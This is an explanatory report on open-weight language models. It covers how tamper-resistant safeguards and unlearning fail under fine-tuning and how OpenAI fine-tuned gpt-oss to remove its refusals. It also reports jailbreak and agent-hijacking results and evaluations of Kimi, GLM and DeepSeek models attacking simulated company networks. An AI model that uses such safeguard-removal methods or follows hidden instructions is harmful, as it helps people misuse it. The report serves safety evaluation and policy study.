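Other teams had already found that defences fail under attacks their designers did not try. Qi and colleagues (2024) retested two well-known defences, RepNoise and TAR, with small changes such as a different random seed or prompt format, and reached different conclusions from the original papers. Casper and colleagues write that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best defences last only several hundred training steps.

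TAR also shows how much a defence can reduce a model's performance. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, it lowered Llama 3 8B's worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before anyone attacked it, the defended model scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. A developer would have little reason to release such a model when users could choose an undefended competitor.

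### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model instead of teaching the model not to use it. A developer might use it to try to make a model unable to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, even if someone removed its refusals.

Circuit breaking is one method of suppressing a model's knowledge of an unwanted subject. The developer trains the model so that its activations change greatly when it processes text on that subject but stay the same for other text. This disrupts the model's processing of the subject and usually prevents good answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that it suppressed knowledge of biological threats about as well as removing the subject from the training data, as long as nobody changed the weights.

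When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working. The articles were not about biological threats and could hardly have retaught the models that knowledge, so it was evidently still in the weights.

Another idea is to teach a model false information about a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers to include errors, then added the altered papers to the training data. This did no better than leaving the subject out, and it often increased the models' scores on questions about biological threats. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess the right answers to multiple-choice questions.

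### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material before a model can learn from it. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether filtering lasts longer than safeguards added after pretraining. They filtered out biology related to biological weapons and tested the models' knowledge of it with questions that experts had designed to be harmless in themselves.

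The filter first searches every document for terms from a list that Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then sorts the rest into documents about the unwanted subject and documents about ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

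The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model used unfiltered data. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. For another version, the team used the classifier to filter the data for the last 50 billion tokens, which included more scientific text, and kept more of the harmless documents.

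What the models knew was hard to measure because language models can often guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. On the original test, picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

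Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. These tests may miss some effects, and a working biologist would notice the missing knowledge sooner than most users.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for about 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking.

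| Test | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the removed subject | Resisted for about 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | No effect | Soon stopped working |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

To test whether the models could use information in the prompt, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models had not learned the subject, but they answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented them from doing so, but no defence worked once the team also fine-tuned the models.

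This is a serious limitation because many language models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. Their reply is less convincing if the model can explain the paper to a beginner or combine it with several others. But a model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at finding the right papers, as human beginners are. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

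Other researchers still need to attack the filtered models more thoroughly. The 10,000-step figure comes from the models' developers, and earlier defences looked stronger in their designers' tests than in independent ones. The models were also far less capable than current ones. A larger model might learn the subject from fewer documents, including some the filter missed, and might relearn it faster during fine-tuning.

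### Where filtering has worked less well

OpenAI also filtered data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned that model to estimate its worst-case risks and, according to Casper and colleagues, found the filtering ineffective. It is hard for outsiders to tell why it failed when O'Brien and colleagues had succeeded, because developers of leading models usually don't publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

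Filtering also seems to work poorly against simple behaviours such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

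The proposed explanation is that learning a behaviour takes far less information than learning a technical skill. A model trained only on polite text still learns the words and grammar needed for an insult, and a few examples can show it how to combine them. It can't work out the result of an obscure laboratory experiment by recombining what it has learned. Training on harmful text may also help a model recognise what it should refuse. This explanation fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it on a wide range of subjects.

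The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes filtering as a more robust way to prevent misuse, but concludes that technical protections for open-weight models remain immature. Computer security is especially hard to filter because people use much of the same knowledge to attack and repair systems.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. As Moonshot increased this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although the company had not set out to teach it to attack computers. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, an AI-assisted newsletter article by Maier (2026), explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises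 in its reinforcement learning.

For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both sources but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to produce a working attack within three attempts. The table gives Moonshot's results, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

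| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3. Without the removal, it would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3. The removal reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the model's hacking ability probably came from its general skill at programming and working through long tasks.

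Moonshot also had fewer options than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered their data from the start. K3.1 Pro began with the weights of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot could leave security material out of later training, but it could not easily remove that earlier knowledge. A model pretrained without security material might score lower, though it might also write less secure code.

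Moonshot's own test is not public, so outsiders can't check the scores or judge how hard the tasks are. The British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), had already found K3 well behind the latest leading models on cyber tests, but K3.1 Pro's score rose so much that little can be inferred about it from that finding. Still, Moonshot published an unflattering result when it showed how little the removal achieved, and few developers publish a comparison with and without a safeguard.

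AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links Moonshot's decision to growing fears that autonomous AI could increase hacking. Moonshot said it did not want an open model to exceed the hacking ability already available elsewhere. By its account, K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting them check old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes this argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't verify the comparison with closed models.

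The 81.0% score is for the model as Moonshot released it. Now that the weights are public, someone with suitable data could fine-tune it to recover some of the missing skill, and might need little training because the model is already very capable.

### What "costly to undo" can promise

No known safeguard in an open model is permanent. Casper and colleagues write that with enough data and fine-tuning, people can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only try to make removing them difficult enough to deter people.

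The cost of computing power is a weak deterrent. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips. If each chip cost $2 an hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for the slightly older H100, the attack would cost about $68. Larger models would cost more to fine-tune, but an attacker who can afford 100 fine-tuning steps can probably afford several thousand.

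The need for data may be a stronger deterrent. The biology papers and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a wider project that cost its creators more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material would be harder to collect and require more expertise, and people with that expertise may have less need for a language model. O'Brien and colleagues caution that nobody knows how good the data must be for an attack to work, so a cheaper collection might be enough.

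The difficulty of removing a safeguard is also less protection once one person has removed it and uploaded the altered weights, because everyone else need only download them. People have already done this thousands of times with refusals. They may do it less with safeguards against dangerous biology, because someone who has spent years collecting the data may want to keep the result secret or fear prosecution for sharing it.

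A safeguard that is hard to undo can still prevent accidents. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is unlikely to restore knowledge about biological weapons by mistake, but it could easily weaken the model's refusals. Such a safeguard can also stop people with little skill or patience, at least until someone else publishes a copy without it.

Even a durable safeguard protects only one model. A would-be hacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited could switch to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which solved more of Moonshot's test tasks. Durable safeguards would therefore reduce misuse most if the developers of all comparable open models adopted them.

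## How to test a model that anyone can change

Testing an open-weight model as released does not show what people could turn it into. A developer can learn more by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025, though a stronger attacker might still go further. After release, outsiders can run their own tests without asking permission, but nobody can recall the model if they find a problem.

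### The worst case within a budget

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a private copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy beat an expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have shown how reliably it refused, but not how well it could answer if trained to comply.

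The developer needs to estimate the greatest harm that anyone could do with a modified version, given a limited budget of money, data and skill. Let θ stand for the released weights, M(B) for all the modifications that someone could make with budget B, and H for the harm that a model makes possible. The worst case is then

H_max(B) = max H(m(θ)), taken over every modification m in M(B).

A tester can try only a few of these modifications, so the worst result found is a lower bound on the true worst case. If three attacks raise a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge to 30%, 45% and 52%, the worst case is at least 52%, and a fourth attack might show that it is higher. The bound applies to the test score, which is only a stand-in for harm, because an attacker would also need equipment, materials and practical skill.

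The result of a test depends heavily on the resources the tester assumes people have for changing the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four groups: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with one server, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. Ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered, so a developer should test against the resources of the best-equipped group that is likely to share its altered models.

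People can also do more with the same budget over time, so a test result can go out of date even though the weights have not changed. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can significantly raise a model's abilities above the level its developer advertised.

### What prompts fail to find

Most safety tests only send prompts to a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied what such tests miss. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of dangerous biology, then attacked 65 versions of the model in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts, and six changed the weights or internal activations.

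The table gives scores on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and for the best version from each of four methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
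| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge. Tampering brought back most of that knowledge and took less computing power than the leading prompt attacks. TAR held up best, but its models often produced text that wasn't fluent.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also contributed a prompt attack that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 versions. Tampering tests can therefore help with closed models too, because if changing the weights doesn't bring out an ability, a clever prompt probably won't either.

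Tse and colleagues go further, claiming that simulated tampering gives an upper bound on what people could extract. This holds only if no real attacker could do better than the simulation, and in Che and colleagues' own tests a prompt sometimes did better. The experiment also covered only one family of small models. Multiple-choice questions test a model's knowledge, not whether it could guide a beginner through using that knowledge.

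### OpenAI's attack on its own model

For the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That last assumption is more about skill than money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

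The team used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without making the model less capable. For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. For cybersecurity, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

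The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High" capability. OpenAI's safety policy defines High in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table summarises the results of OpenAI's own biology tests.

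| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Better | Worse | About the same |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Worse | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
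| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran further tests. On four automated tests, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web search. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3, according to OpenAI's model card.

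After the cybersecurity training, the model's score on professional-level challenges was slightly higher, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score remained below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Many failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or stopped too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

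OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The company also considered marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model in August 2025.

The comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools. That strengthens the case that its marginal risk was small. But the result also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the study. A developer can make its marginal risk look smaller by waiting for competitors to release something similar. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases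 could reach High in small steps, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### What the gpt-oss study left out

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 and considers that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent ones. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make in 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

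METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Readers therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss or o3 came to the threshold, only that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

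The study also excluded attackers with more resources than it assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but others could build on its work for a fraction of the original cost.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model could do. Their training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used fairly simple tools, although earlier research found that more elaborate ones improve results. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

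OpenAI mainly argued that gpt-oss was weaker than a closed model it already considered acceptable. Developers of stronger open models may not be able to make that argument. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology since July 2025. Kimi K2.6, released in 2026, scores more than ten points higher than gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

### How much testing developers publish

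Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. The table compares what four developers have published about their safety testing.

| Model | Published safety testing |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 (Meta) | Attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, with no reported tampering |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Adversarial fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity, with outside review of the method |
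| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | No results for cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Scores on two public hacking tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Scores on a private hacking test, with and without security data in training |

Developers may run tests they do not publish, so a gap in the table does not prove that nobody ran a test. But outsiders cannot judge the quality of unpublished tests. Casper and colleagues also worry that, without standard tampering tests, developers could add superficial safeguards that make a model look safer than it is.

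Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, became more cautious during 2026. In August it said GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting software flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to do safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners evaluated the model during the delay.

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. They call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also recommend stricter capability limits than for closed models, because the developer cannot add controls after release. These recommendations do not bind other developers.

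### Outside tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks and compared the models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's API.

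When CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, says agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than leading American models were.

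The jailbreak results matter to a company that uses a model unchanged and wants it to refuse harmful requests. They are much less informative about determined attackers, who can remove refusals from an open model, as OpenAI had already done with gpt-oss. The hijacking results are more useful for judging open models, because the victim is the person running the agent, who has no reason to remove its defences.

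CAISI tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks that required developing a working attack on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

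In August the non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks.

The two evaluations agree on practical hacking tasks. They seem to disagree about refusals because CAISI also asked obviously malicious questions, which the model was more likely to recognise. For biology, the difference may come from the choice of questions. Either result alone could mislead readers about how often the model refuses.

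CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not test a version with the refusals removed. Removing refusals would have made little difference on the hacking tasks, since the model already complied. Further training in hacking, which OpenAI tried with gpt-oss, might have made the model more capable, but CAISI did not test this.

### Testing without permission

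Several other groups also tested GLM-5.2. The security company Irregular ran its own copy for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* included the model in a wider comparison. None of them needed Z.ai's permission to download it. Z.ai could not have cut off access to prevent another test if it had disliked CAISI's findings.

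A closed model's abilities are harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete its hacking benchmark. These refusals help prevent misuse, but they also kept SaferAI from learning how capable the model was. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview with their external safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

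Closed developers can also withhold a model. In September 2026 AISI reportedly did not receive new OpenAI and Anthropic models for testing, although it had usually tested such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US authorities had tested the models. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which were already on sale. AISI could presumably still test them as a paying customer, but only with their safeguards on and too late to influence the release.

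Open-weight developers can also refuse to share a model before release, and outsiders then have to wait for the weights. The advantage of openness comes after release, when any group with enough hardware can test the model as often as it likes.

Outsiders can also check a developer's scores using the same weights. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported results on two benchmarks, which helped to rule out mistakes in its own setup. It had done the same with one benchmark when it evaluated DeepSeek V4. But scores can differ even when the weights are the same. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on maths benchmarks without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, so evaluators also need to publish their settings.

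### Faults found after release

Outside testing helps the developer of a closed model more directly, because that developer can change the model or withdraw it. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, the developer can warn people and hosts can stop offering the model, but anyone with a copy can keep using it. Publishing the finding may also draw attackers to the model. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models, although outsiders have the least access at that stage.

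The number of modified versions also makes testing difficult. Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests can take up to 360 runs per model. Testing all 146 known descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 this way would take up to 52,560 runs.

A thorough test of the original model can cover many of its descendants, because the testers try to anticipate how others will modify it. But it may not cover long chains of changes. Suppose a developer tests what an attacker could do with $1 million, and another company then spends $5 million improving the model and publishes the new version. An attacker with $1 million can start from that version and give it abilities that the original test didn't cover.

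Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a model again after important changes to its training data, post-training methods, architecture or use of tools. But the next developer to change the model may be a small company or a hobbyist who cannot afford such tests.

Hosting platforms could help protect ordinary users by focusing on the few models that receive nearly all downloads. This would do less to stop an attacker, who can choose an obscure model or make a new one and never upload it.

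## What the evidence says about misuse

The clearest evidence of harm from open-weight models concerns image generators, which people have used to make sexual images of adults and children. For language models, most of the evidence comes from tests. In 2026 the best open models could attack simulated company networks about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. It is much harder to tell how many real crimes open language models have contributed to, because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

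### Marginal risk

Someone who wants to write a fraudulent email can use an open-weight model, a closed chatbot or an example from the internet. If all three work equally well, the open model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do, is zero. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

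One of their examples is sexual images that show a real person without that person's consent. The models involved are image generators such as Stable Diffusion, not language models. The six steps work as follows:

1. Identify the threat. Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk. People had long done this with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping software. One bot on the messaging app Telegram produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
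3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. Restricting the software does little, because it runs on ordinary computers and has already spread widely.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and then share the altered model, which takes much less skill to use than Photoshop. Closed developers can enforce restrictions on such requests, but users of open models can easily get around them. By early 2024 there were several documented incidents with real victims.
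5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Nobody can stop the spread of image generators that run on a phone. Websites can remove models tailored to this purpose, though, and platforms can remove the images. Lawmakers have proposed penalties, which may be hard to enforce on anonymous or encrypted channels.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people can keep misusing the existing ones. If large platforms remove the images, people may move to smaller ones.

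Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk in this case. Later evidence on child abuse images supports their conclusion. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's explanation that offenders prefer open models because they can use them offline on their own devices, where there is little opportunity to moderate or detect what they make.

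These findings do not apply directly to language models. An image generator can produce the harmful material by itself, but a language model that explains how to attack a network or grow a virus supplies only part of what an attacker needs.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same six steps to cyberattacks that use automated searches for software flaws and got a different result, rating the marginal risk of open models as low. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools with better access to the systems being searched. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. But they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved so much since 2024 that both assumptions need rechecking.

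### The rising baseline

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model can complete 3 percentage points more of a set of attacks than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, yet together they have added 30 points. OpenAI's researchers warned of this problem in their study of gpt-oss.

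Kapoor and colleagues' method allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones. For example, an assessor can compare an open release with the open models available on a fixed date, or with an API release of the same model if the assessor also checks how well the API's safeguards work.

This reply works only if the assessor states the baseline and keeps to it. Comparing a model with the latest open models shows whether withholding it would prevent much harm, since nobody can withdraw the models already released. A baseline set at a fixed date is better for judging whether open models as a whole have become more dangerous. Developers have an incentive to choose whichever comparison makes their release look safest. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro's hacking ability with that of closed models that had been public for at least three months, a standard that loosens as closed models improve.

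The method's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh the risks of a release against the benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### AISI's tests of hacking ability

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and the most capable model in its tests has consistently been a closed one. In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were probably the most capable open models when they were released.

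One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes and working out how a program functions. Eighteen tasks suited a technically minded person with little security knowledge, 25 suited someone with one to three years of experience, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight suited an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI has 96 such tasks but used only 70 so it could compare the results with earlier results.

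The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
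|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones falls outside that range, so the estimate fits the best open model better than open models in general. Open models also improved rapidly in earlier NIST tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek R1 scored 16.7% and Kimi K2 Thinking, released later in 2025, scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

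The open models were also cheaper. One full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At list prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro on the range about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, though extra runs do not help with a step the model cannot do.

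The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few of them. When a model stalled partway through, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI probably also underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Refusals were a minor obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few tasks, AISI tried again.

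In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that the lag between closed and open models might not predict when open models would match them.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

At first, test results for Kimi K3 suggested that open models would take a while to match those advances. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The benchmark's stages range from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses.

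Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, so its score must reflect progress on earlier stages. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying without being noticed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

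The comparison understates K3's usefulness to criminals in one respect, because the testers switched off the US models' external safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The results were preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests that UK AISI and CAISI could run.

K3 did well on general tests but was initially poor at hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. If Moonshot had trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, it would have learned less about attacking software.

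AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares K3's successor with the leading closed model of June 2026. AISI used three new ranges with stronger security measures. The results in the table come from Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts |
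| A harder version of Doing Life | Completed once | Came close |
| Zero Energy, the hardest range | Not completed | Not completed |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, even though Moonshot had tried to reduce its hacking ability, and each successful attack cost about $42. The cyber ranges had no human defenders, and AISI cautioned that the results do not necessarily mean that a model could break into a well-defended network.

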